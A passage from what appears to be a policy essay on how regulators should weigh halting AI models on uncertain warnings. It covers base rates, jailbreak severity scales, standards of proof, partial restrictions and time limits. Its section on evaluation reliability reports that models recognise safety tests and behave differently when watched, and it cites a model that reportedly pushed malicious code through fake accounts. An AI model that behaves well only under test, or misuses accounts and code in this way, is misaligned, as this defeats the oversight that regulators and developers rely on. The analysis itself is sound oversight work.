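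Now suppose a second team can repeat the test independently in one day. Leaving the model running for that day has an expected cost of $0.6 million (30% of $2 million). The regulator then follows the second result for the remaining 29 days. There is a 7.0% chance that the model is safe and the second test wrongly flags it as dangerous, which would cost $29 million, and a 5.9% chance that the model is dangerous and the second test misses it, which would cost $58 million. The total expected cost is about $6 million, a third of the expected cost without the second test.

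Halting the model during that day is a separate decision that depends on the daily harm. In the table, the cost of a halt stays at $1 million a day.

| Preventable harm per day | Break-even probability | After one warning (30%) | If the second test finds nothing (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 33% | Keep it running during the test | Keep it running |
| $5 million | 17% | Halt it during the test | Let it resume |
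| $15 million | 6% | Halt it | Keep it halted |

In the last row, the second test can't change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for it before ordering the full 30-day halt. Letting the model run for another day while waiting for a test makes sense only if the result could change the decision and the expected harm during that day is less than the expected cost of a one-day halt. Waiting is especially dangerous if the whole loss could occur within that day, for example because the developer is about to publish the model's weights.

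The 77% figure depends on the two tests being independent. Two teams that use the same prompts, or the same AI model to grade the answers, may make the same mistakes. Suppose the second test repeats the first result half the time, right or wrong, and is otherwise independent. After a first warning, a second would then follow for 90% of dangerous releases and 55% of safe ones. That second warning would multiply the odds by only 1.6, raising the probability from 30% to 41%. If the second test always repeated the first, it would add nothing. Before counting a confirmation, a regulator should therefore ask how the second team could have reached a different answer. Using a different method often adds more evidence than repeating the original one.

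### Added risk

Even a confirmed warning may not justify a halt. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain something that any search engine can find, stopping the model prevents almost no harm. The decision should depend on the risk the model adds, which testers can estimate by giving the same task to other tools an attacker could use. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could match what a jailbroken Fable 5 had done in the report that prompted the June 2026 directive.

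That post also proposes four criteria for rating the severity of a jailbreak, which Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The highest score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
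2. Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique would need to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, scores zero.

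A later draft from Anthropic adds the scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but they can't lower it.

The draft illustrates added risk with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every security scanner already detects it. Estimates of added risk can therefore go out of date quickly as other tools improve, and a justified halt may become pointless within a few months.

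The criteria help estimate harm. Capability gain and breadth indicate how much damage attackers could do, and the other two indicate how much of that damage could happen before full review ends. But the scheme covers only cybersecurity, and it rates capability gain as high mainly for jailbreaks that help experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners carry out attacks that experts already know might do more damage than its score suggests.

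Comparing each model with the others can also mislead a regulator. If three models share a weakness, a regulator who considered them one at a time would leave all three running, because attackers could switch from any halted model to the other two. The regulator should also estimate what halting all three would prevent. FAR.AI's results make this a practical concern, since two of the four models it tested were so easy to break.

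It also matters who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has reported many jailbreaks to developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. A shared scale would narrow these disputes only if someone other than the developer could apply it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own scale, modeled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it rates similar qualities: capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

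### The legal ladder of proof

The law rarely expresses its standards of proof as probabilities, but they can be put in rough order.

| Standard | What it requires | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| More than a hypothetical risk | Some scientific basis for thinking the risk is real | None given |
| Serious question | A claim that is not frivolous | None given |
| Reasonable grounds | More than suspicion, but less than the ordinary civil standard | Below 50% |
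| More likely than not | The ordinary civil standard | Just over 50% |
| Clear and convincing | A high probability | About 60% to 75% |

The lowest standard comes from a case about antibiotics in animal feed. In 1998 the EU withdrew its authorization of virginiamycin, which farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria in humans, which could make related medicines useless. The manufacturer, Pfizer Animal Health, sued. It had some support from the EU's own scientific advisers, who did not think the evidence justified a ban.

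In a case brought by Pfizer, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled in 2002 that officials need not wait for conclusive evidence that a risk is real or of how serious it would be. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, or on conjecture without scientific support. They must first assess how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If they reject their advisers' opinion, they must give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

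The figure for reasonable grounds follows from *Mugesera v. Canada* (2005), in which Canada's Supreme Court placed that standard between mere suspicion and the balance of probabilities. The range for clear and convincing evidence comes from *United States v. Fatico* (1978), in which a federal trial judge in New York asked his colleagues to put numbers on the standards. Few replied, and one called the standard elusive and unhelpful, so the range is only a rough guide.

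In the base-rate example, one warning, at 30%, might raise a serious question or provide reasonable grounds, but it would not meet the ordinary civil standard. Two independent warnings, at 77%, would satisfy even the judges in *Fatico* who set the highest figure. Two warnings from overlapping tests, at 41%, would fall short of the civil standard, though they might sound as impressive in court as two independent ones.

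The Pfizer standard, like the benzene standard, applies to whether a risk exists, so a regulator could meet it even if the disaster is unlikely.

A fixed standard of proof does not adjust for the size of the potential harm. When preventable harm is $15 million a day, the break-even probability is 6%, but a regulator held to the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" could not act on a single warning.

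### How reliable model evaluations are

All these calculations depend on how often tests detect dangerous models, and work from 2025 and 2026 gives reason to doubt the tests. The best-documented example is a series of reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models, with reviews by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated as "very low, but not fully negligible" the risk that models deployed in summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was also very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

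In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

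METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside regulator therefore can't check METR's conclusion from the published version, and would need either to get similar access or to trust METR.

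METR's agreement with Anthropic that the risk was low is weaker support than it seems. If a method would produce a finding of low risk whether the true risk was low or moderate, that finding should hardly change anyone's estimate. And if the models were safe mainly because of what they could not yet do, the conclusion does not apply to a more capable successor.

Tests can also become less useful as models improve. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. The blogger also points out that Anthropic had belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological requests. Anyone who relied on the filter during those months would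 have underestimated the risk.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic examines transcripts of its automated safety tests with tools that read a model's internal states, then scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

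The effect could be large. Suppose half of the dangerous models that would have failed the test in the base-rate example recognize the test and behave well. The test then catches 40% of dangerous releases instead of 80%. A clean result lowers the probability of danger from 5% to only 3.4%, instead of to 1.2%. A larger share of warnings also comes from safe models, so the probability of danger after a warning is 17% instead of 30%.

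Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, if the model takes risks in what it believes is a simulation that it would avoid elsewhere. After the AISI test, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Until that disagreement is resolved, a regulator should not treat the newer models' good behavior as strong evidence that they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common, and models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

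Better access would make some of these problems easier to find, such as missing transcripts and broken filters, but it wouldn't by itself reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

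### Acting on thin evidence

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have established that it is real. The EU's treaties include the principle but do not define it, and the Pfizer judgment is one of the main attempts to set its limits.

Its supporters argue that for some dangers, conclusive evidence comes only after the harm has happened. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says, "We can't wait until Americans are harmed to act." It would have the government define hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear facilities, with independent examiners inside the companies. The argument is stronger because developers control much of the evidence and current tests have weaknesses. If tests often miss the danger, a lack of alarming results is poor evidence of safety.

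People who want evidence first can point to the base-rate example, in which 70% of single warnings are false. If every warning led to a halt, most halts would be wrongful, and developers and users might start to ignore them. Rivals could also produce warnings easily. Critics of the precautionary principle add that it invites arbitrary decisions because it does not specify how much evidence is enough. They also argue that officials who concentrate on one risk tend to overlook the risks they themselves create. For example, halting a model that customers use to repair security flaws leaves those flaws open longer.

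Much of this disagreement disappears once the two sides separate how likely harm is from how likely it must be to justify a pause. Severe potential harm lowers that threshold, as supporters of precaution argue, but it does not make a warning more reliable.

The decision is harder when experts disagree about the probability of danger. If a model has a new capability and no comparable release has gone through full review, one expert might put the chance of danger at 2% and another at 40%. With a break-even probability of 10%, the first would let the deployment continue and the second would pause it. Developers' policies rarely resolve such disagreements. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that these policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

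In that situation, a quick independent test is usually more useful than further argument about the starting figure. The regulator will need the developer's cooperation to run it, but a refusal is also evidence. Suppose developers of dangerous models refuse such a test 60% of the time, and developers of safe ones refuse 20% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. A refusal then triples the odds that the release is dangerous. If the probability was 30% after one warning, it rises to 56%.

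## Weighing the harm of halting against the harm of continuing

To decide whether to halt a model, the regulator needs a well-supported probability of danger and an estimate of the harm each error would cause. The fraud example used assumed figures of $60 million for wrongful continuation and $30 million for a wrongful halt. With a real model, the harm from wrongful continuation is usually harder to estimate, because it depends on what people would do during the halt.

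### Counting only avoidable harm

The regulator should count only harm that a halt would avoid. This leaves out harm that has already happened, harm that would continue during a halt, and harm that the full review will finish in time to prevent.

Harm continues during a halt partly because misusers switch to other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports an August 2025 comparison by OpenAI, in which the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a biological-risk test of practical know-how and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. An attacker who lost access to the closed model could have downloaded one nearly as good. The gap may be wider on other tasks or with newer models, so a regulator needs a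 current comparison for the misuse described in the warning.

Other misusers already have a copy of the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. One skilled team can do this and republish the model for people who could not do it themselves. But the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so shutting down a hosted version may still stop many unskilled misusers. Determined users can also evade a partial restriction, for example by opening new accounts or hiding their location.

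A regulator can make these assumptions explicit by estimating them for each group. With invented figures, the $4 million of daily harm in the fraud example might break down like this:

| Group | Daily harm | Share a halt would prevent | Avoidable harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled opportunists | $2 million | 85% | $1.7 million |
| Organized gangs that can switch models | $1.5 million | 20% | $0.3 million |
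| People running their own copies | $0.5 million | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $4 million | 50% | $2 million |

If an easy-to-use substitute appeared and the share for opportunists fell to 25%, avoidable harm would drop to $0.8 million a day. The break-even probability would rise from 33% to 56%.

Evasion reduces the harm a halt prevents more than the harm it causes, because honest customers usually comply. A bank will stop using a prohibited model, but a fraud gang may look for another copy. A halt can even make some misuse harder to detect. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot monitor how people use published weights or trace misuse back to its source. If a gang moves from a hosted model that keeps logs to a downloaded one, investigators lose those logs, and the regulator should subtract that loss from the harm the halt prevents.

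### Hosted access and published weights

The developer of a hosted model can cut off access today, restore it next week and install a fix for every user at once. But restoring access does not undo what happened before or during the halt, such as a leak of source code or a customer's missed deadline.

Publishing a model's weights is much harder to reverse than keeping the model closed because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can always publish the weights later but cannot take them back. Fixes to an open model reach only the users who choose to install them. If the model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the remaining options are outside the developer's control, such as better defenses against the attacks it makes possible.

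Harm that occurs after the review still counts if the step that makes it unavoidable would happen during the review. A halt is therefore most valuable just before a developer releases a model's weights. Suppose the fraud warning concerns a model at that stage. Delaying the release for a 30-day review costs $30 million if the warning is wrong. If the warning is right, the release would cause $2 million of avoidable harm a day for 300 days, or $600 million, so the break-even probability is 5%. If an equally capable open model will appear anyway after 90 days, the avoidable harm falls to $180 million and the break-even probability rises to 14%.

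Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, describes this kind of precaution as buying an option. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Delaying publication keeps that ability, because the developer can still publish after the review. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in a similar way. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more users got access, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But delay can hold up safety research that requires direct access to the weights, and it can leave some organizations without a model they need to run without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

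### What users and developers lose

A halt imposes many kinds of loss, some easier to repair than others. Lichtman gives three reasons a loss may be irreparable. Sometimes no payment could make up for it, as with wrongful imprisonment. Sometimes money would be enough, but the person responsible cannot pay or keeps the money out of reach. Most often, money would be enough, but a court cannot work out how much.

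| Who loses | Example | Can anyone repair it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A bookkeeper does a month's accounts by hand | Mostly, with money, although small losses across many users are hard to measure |
| Dependent businesses | A company whose only product runs on the model cannot pay its staff | Yes, if money arrives in time, but reviving a closed business is much harder |
| Security teams | A hospital stops searching its software for flaws, and attackers find one first | The search can resume, but the stolen records stay stolen |
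| Patients | A doctor loses a tool that flags dangerous drug combinations | Not if a patient dies or suffers permanent injury |
| The developer | Customers sign one-year contracts with a rival | Partly: lost sales are measurable, but a lost lead is hard to value |

Substitutes also reduce the losses that a halt causes customers. A regulator who assumes that criminals will switch models within a day should not assume that every honest customer will be without one for a month. Some customers do switch more slowly, such as hospitals that have to approve new software. Security teams that already run open-weight models on their own equipment would lose less if any one provider were halted. The regulator can ask the largest customers whether they have a tested replacement.

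A regulator may also value the developer's losses differently from a court. If $10 million of sales moves to a rival with an equally good product, a court would count the whole amount as hardship to the developer, even though the public loses very little.

### Counting irreparable benefits

Lichtman proposes counting the irreparable benefits a mistaken decision gives one party as well as the harms it does to the other. He imagines a company with a patent on a chemical process that reduces mutations in animal cells, and a competitor researching a similar process. If a court wrongly lets the research continue, the patent holder suffers a loss and the competitor gets a head start it had no right to. If the court wrongly stops the research, the competitor suffers a loss and the patent holder gets months of undeserved protection.

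Lichtman would therefore grant an injunction only if

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

Bd is the irreparable benefit to the defendant if the court wrongly refuses the injunction, and Bp is the irreparable benefit to the plaintiff if the court wrongly grants it. The other terms are the same as in Posner's formula.

Suppose the fraud warning came from a rival developer that would permanently gain $30 million from a wrongful halt, and the model's developer would permanently gain $15 million from a wrongful continuation. Counting these gains, a wrongful halt costs $60 million and a wrongful continuation costs $75 million, so the break-even probability rises from 33% to 44%.

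Lichtman argues that private windfalls are worth preventing because they distort incentives, for example by encouraging patent holders to bring weak lawsuits. This argument is persuasive for AI. A developer that profits when its competitors' models are halted has a reason to submit weak warnings about them, and one that keeps the market lead it won with an unsafe model has less reason to test its next model before launch.

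Double counting is a more serious problem. In a dispute over $20, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Lichtman shows that if every gain matches the opponent's loss in this way, his formula gives the same answer as Posner's. He expects irreparable gains and losses to match less often. But when customers move from one AI developer to another, much of the rival's gain is the halted developer's loss. A regulator that counts both the gain and the loss from a wrongful halt, but leaves out the equivalent gains from wrongful continuation, will overstate the harm of halting.

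In *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, Petty (2007) responds that benefits should weigh less than harms, partly because people dislike a loss about twice as much as they like an equal gain. In one experiment, researchers gave coffee mugs to some participants and invited the others to buy them. The typical owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.75. Petty also argues that benefits are harder to establish, since someone who loses property has almost certainly suffered, but someone who receives more may not value it.

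If the regulator gives benefits half weight in the fraud example, the break-even probability is 40%. The mug experiment is weak support for that discount, because a company comparing profits may not behave like a student with a mug. Petty's point about measurement is stronger, especially for something as vague as a market lead. He also asks whether it is worth adding factors to the test only to discount them. Lichtman would give the most weight to the likely outcome on the merits, which he thinks courts predict more reliably than harms or benefits. A regulator facing a new technical question may not predict the outcome as reliably.

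### The extreme-harm problem

Suppose someone warns that a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe during the review, and that halting it would cost $50 million. The expected cost of continuing is $100 million, so the error-cost rule favors a halt. The break-even probability is about 1 in 200,000. Evidence is rarely precise enough to show that a risk is below that level, so the rule would justify a halt on almost no evidence.

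Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, an idea that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In the paper's description, a person demands resources and threatens an astronomical punishment for refusal. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the punishment is so large that refusing carries more expected harm than giving in.

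Courts faced a similar claim from opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, who feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) applied the "serious questions" test to the opponents' request for an injunction and found that the balance of hardships tipped overwhelmingly in their favor, even after discounting the disaster for its improbability.

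Johnson also shows how much such calculations depend on guesses. In one for an older collider in New York, Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, put its chance at 1 in 10 million a year, and found that ten years of experiments would have a net cost of $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, the value of a life and the yearly benefits of the research, by 30% to 40% and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

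Ignoring every tiny probability would be simple but risky. Johnson, drawing on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains that a reassuring estimate may be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. If 1% of such analyses contain a serious mistake, and the true chance in those cases averages 1 in 1,000, the overall chance is about 1 in 100,000. Ordinary doubt about the developer's analysis is then enough to justify the $50 million halt.

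*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives further reasons to take worst cases seriously. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians tend to delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) explores an alternative to maximizing expected value, based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome, and more likely to reach some. Applied directly to the $50 million halt, this principle does not rank halting against continuing, because continuing is more likely to avoid a $50 million loss and halting is more likely to avoid a $10 trillion one.

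### Limiting the force of extreme claims

One response is to require some evidence before considering the size of the harm. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010) did this when a German woman living in Zurich asked it to make her government seek lower energies at the collider. The court accepted that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability needed to require protection, and even that an apocalyptic outcome must be practically ruled out, as far as science can tell. But it refused to take up her complaint. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges found that she had no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

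The claimant had argued that the limit should stay in place until someone disproved the danger by experiment. The court answered that this would let anyone block any research project by inventing a warning tailored to it. Even though she feared the destruction of the Earth, she still had to show a plausible connection between the experiments and that disaster. An American challenge failed for a similar reason in the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), which required a "credible threat of harm".

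The German court contrasted her case with earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and disputed only whether engineers could control it. Many warnings about AI are closer to the nuclear cases. Nobody doubts that a pathogen can kill, and testers can check whether a model helps people make one. A minimum evidence requirement would admit such a warning if it came with test results, but would exclude a bare assertion that the model might end the world.

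Requiring a plausible mechanism gives up protection against dangers that nobody can yet explain or test, and it depends on someone being able to recognize such a mechanism. Johnson doubts that judges can evaluate particle physics, and suggests that they instead examine how new the theory is, how complicated the safety argument is, and whether the scientists have a stake in the answer. A regulator could examine a developer's safety case the same way.

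Another response is to also count extreme harms from halting. The halted model might have found a flaw in software that controls power grids, or the halt might help a less careful developer take the lead. If halting creates even a 1-in-150,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, its expected cost rises from $50 million to about $117 million, and the regulator should let the model continue. This removes a bias toward halting, but the result now depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure. Developers could also make up extreme harms from halting as easily as critics could make up extreme harms from continuing. The regulator should therefore require the same minimum evidence for both.

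Requiring imminence excludes some claims altogether. If the 1-in-100,000 risk is spread evenly over ten years of use, only about 1/120 of it falls within a 30-day review. The expected cost of continuing is then about $0.8 million, far too little to justify a $50 million halt. If imminence means that the catastrophe itself must be near, a regulator could not stop a developer from publishing weights that terrorists might use three years later. A better test is whether the last chance to prevent the harm will pass during the review. Even with that test, someone has to track the total risk across releases. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a substantial danger although each looks acceptable by itself.

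Capping the length of the halt limits the damage from a false alarm. If the cost is the same every day, a three-day halt costs $5 million instead of $50 million. But a cheaper halt can be justified by a less likely threat. If the whole catastrophe could happen within those three days, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 2 million, so a cap on its own would encourage more baseless warnings. The cap also ends protection too early if testers need more than three days. It works best alongside a minimum evidence requirement, with any extension depending on new evidence.

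### Deaths, rights and injuries to a few people

Some harms are hard to express in dollars, however likely or unlikely they are. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) distinguishes losing flexibility, which an option can preserve, from losing something unique. Paying for a replacement does not make up for a unique loss such as a death.

Analysts can also disagree widely about the dollar value of a life. Posner used only $50,000 per life in his collider calculation, reasoning that people demand disproportionately little money to accept a tiny risk. Johnson objected that a death is equally bad however unlikely it was. He preferred about $5 million, a figure economists had derived from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. That change alone multiplies the estimated cost of human extinction by 100.

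A regulator can avoid putting a dollar value on a life in advance by calculating what a halt would cost per death prevented. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a medical model is recommending dangerous doses. If it is, a halt during the review would prevent six deaths, so the expected number prevented is 1.8. If the halt costs $36 million in lost benefits whether or not the warning is right, that is $20 million per expected death prevented. Officials can compare this with what they spend to save lives elsewhere, and the public can see the tradeoff. If doctors also use the model to catch dangerous drug combinations, and losing it would cause two deaths, the regulator can compare deaths directly. The halt would then be expected to cause two deaths and prevent 1.8.

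Rights raise a different difficulty, because many people think no amount of convenience for others justifies violating them. US courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. Lichtman calls the idea that money can't make up for such a loss "ridiculous", since an activist who misses one demonstration might happily accept funding for ten more. He thinks the real problem is that courts cannot estimate the right amount. His argument is less convincing when a model has exposed someone's medical records, because no payment makes the records private again. Treating rights as absolute limits would avoid putting a value on them, but it wouldn't settle what to do when a halt would block some people's lawful speech and continuing would expose other people's records.

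Totals also don't show how losses are distributed. Suppose that keeping a model running during the review saves a million customers $2 each but exposes ten people to losses of $100,000 each. The totals favor continuing, $2 million to $1 million, but each victim loses 50,000 times what each customer gains. If the developer can disable the feature that causes the losses, the regulator may be able to protect the ten people at little cost. If not, giving them priority means accepting a net loss of $1 million, and the regulator should say so openly. A halt can also cause large losses for a few people, such as a blind person who relies on the model to read. The regulator should therefore estimate the largest individual losses on each side as well as the totals.

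## Setting the scope, duration and compensation terms of a halt

A regulator can often reduce a danger without withdrawing the model. It can order the developer to block one function, add a filter, stop new sign-ups or serve only customers with verified identities. Bray points out that the burden of an injunction depends on its scope, so a judge has to consider every order the court could issue. The same is true of halts, and each measure has its own break-even probability.

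### Choosing how much to restrict

In the fraud example, withdrawing the model would prevent $2 million of harm a day if the warning is right and cost $1 million a day if it is wrong. Suppose the criminals mostly use the model to write and send messages in bulk. The table adds one restriction at a time, and its figures are invented.

| Restrictions in force | Harm prevented per day | Cost per day | Break-even, compared with no restriction | Break-even for the latest step |
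|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block bulk messaging | $0.9 million | $0.05 million | 5% | 5% |
| Also filter requests that look like fraud | $1.4 million | $0.15 million | 10% | 17% |
| Also stop new sign-ups | $1.6 million | $0.25 million | 14% | 33% |
| Also limit use to verified customers | $1.8 million | $0.5 million | 22% | 56% |
| Withdraw the model | $2 million | $1 million | 33% | 71% |

The first two restrictions prevent 70% of the avoidable harm for 15% of the cost of withdrawal, so together they are worthwhile even at a probability of 10%. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 33%. But once the other four restrictions are in place, withdrawing the model prevents only another $0.2 million of harm a day and costs another $0.5 million, so it is worthwhile only above 71%.

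If the regulator puts the probability at 40%, it should block bulk messaging, add the filter and stop new sign-ups. The expected cost over 30 days is $9.3 million, compared with $18 million for withdrawal and $24 million for doing nothing. At 30%, the probability after a single warning, a regulator that could only withdraw the model or do nothing would do nothing. If it can also impose partial restrictions, it should block bulk messaging and add the filter.

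Severe harm still justifies going further. If every figure for harm were ten times larger, the last step, withdrawing the model, would be worthwhile at any probability above 20%, so a regulator who estimates the probability at 40% should take it.

These results depend on the restrictions working. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 ended because of a classifier, a program that screens requests, but a classifier that nobody has tried to evade may prevent much less harm than its developer expects. If the danger is serious and the regulator has only the developer's assurance that the classifier works, the regulator can withdraw the model for the day or two that outside testers need to try to evade it.

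The order must also specify what it restricts. Under Rule 65, reproduced by the University of Iowa, every injunction must state its reasons and describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. A usable order would name the model versions, the blocked function and each route by which customers reach it, because an instruction to "prevent misuse" would give a developer very little guidance. An injunction binds the parties, their employees and anyone acting in concert with them who has actual notice of it. A cloud company that resells the model may not fall into any of these groups, so a regulator with authority over both companies should address the order to both.

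### Time limits and renewal

The 14-day limit on restraining orders issued without notice is one of several protections for a party that the judge has not heard. The order must explain why the injury is irreparable and why the judge acted without notice. The restrained party can ask the court to lift the order on two days' notice. The judge can extend the order for good cause, but for no longer than the original period, and must record the reasons. The court must schedule a hearing on a preliminary injunction as early as possible. If the party that obtained the order does not pursue its request at that hearing, the court must dissolve the order.

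Without such deadlines, the party that obtained a halt has little reason to hurry, because it already has what it wanted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the U.S. stock market, was in that position in the Supreme Court case *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). Congress had authorized the SEC to suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. In April 1975 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because Canadian police were investigating suspected manipulation of its shares. It then issued 36 more ten-day orders in a row, and trading did not resume until May 1976. An earlier series of orders had already stopped trading in the stock for almost 14 months.

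Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 shares, challenged the orders and won. The Court held that one set of circumstances could support only one ten-day suspension, even if the SEC reconsidered the public interest every ten days. A newly discovered scheme might justify another suspension. The Court understood the power as meant to protect investors while the SEC prepared a longer remedy, such as an injunction. The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence to obtain. The Court replied that Congress had decided ten days was enough to gather the evidence, and noted that the SEC had requested an injunction against the company when it began the earlier series of suspensions.

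Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but would have allowed some consecutive suspensions in an emergency, for example if the SEC could not adequately inform the public within ten days. A similar exception makes some sense for AI, since carefully testing a model can take longer than ten days. But the exception would need its own limit. Justice Brennan noted that the SEC had kept one stock suspended for 13 years.

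*Sloan* interpreted a single statute, so Congress could authorize longer halts for AI models. The Court would expect that authorization to be clear, because it called suspending trading for even ten days without a hearing "an awesome power".

Short orders also tend to expire before an appeals court can review them. No suspension was in force when the Court decided Sloan's case, and it ruled only because the SEC was reasonably likely to do the same thing to him again. A developer subject to a two-week halt might not get a ruling until long after it ends, so a quick way to challenge the halt is more useful than a right to appeal.

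### Stronger evidence for longer halts

When costs accumulate steadily, a long halt has the same break-even probability as a short one, but more money is at stake, so the regulator needs a more reliable estimate of the danger. A long halt also gives testers time to look for the suspected fault, and if they don't find it, that is evidence of safety.

A regulator could use a schedule like this one, which borrows its 14-day and 90-day limits from Rule 65 and the pesticide law:

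| Length of halt | Evidence required | Developer's chance to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 days | A specific report that someone can check, such as an output with the account name and time | After the halt begins |
| Up to 14 days | Someone other than the original source has reproduced the fault | In writing, with a prompt decision |
| Up to 90 days | An independent test using a different method, and estimates of added risk and of the costs on both sides | At a hearing before the extension |
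| Over 90 days | Full review is under way, and its results so far support continuing the halt | At a further hearing |

When the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, the break-even probability may be so low that a regulator should extend the halt on weaker evidence than the schedule requires. The regulator should then explain why it could not get better evidence in the time available.

The regulator should have to justify each renewal, because no full review has found against the developer. If the developer had to prove that the halt should end, the regulator could prolong it by doing nothing. But if the developer withholds logs or refuses a test, the regulator should be able to renew the halt on that ground alone until the developer cooperates.

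A strict deadline can also put a dangerous model back into full use because a laboratory is a week late. One solution is to replace an expired withdrawal with the next narrower restriction instead of lifting all restrictions. In the fraud example, the model would return for verified customers only, which costs half as much as withdrawal and still prevents 90% of the avoidable harm.

### Conditions for lifting the halt

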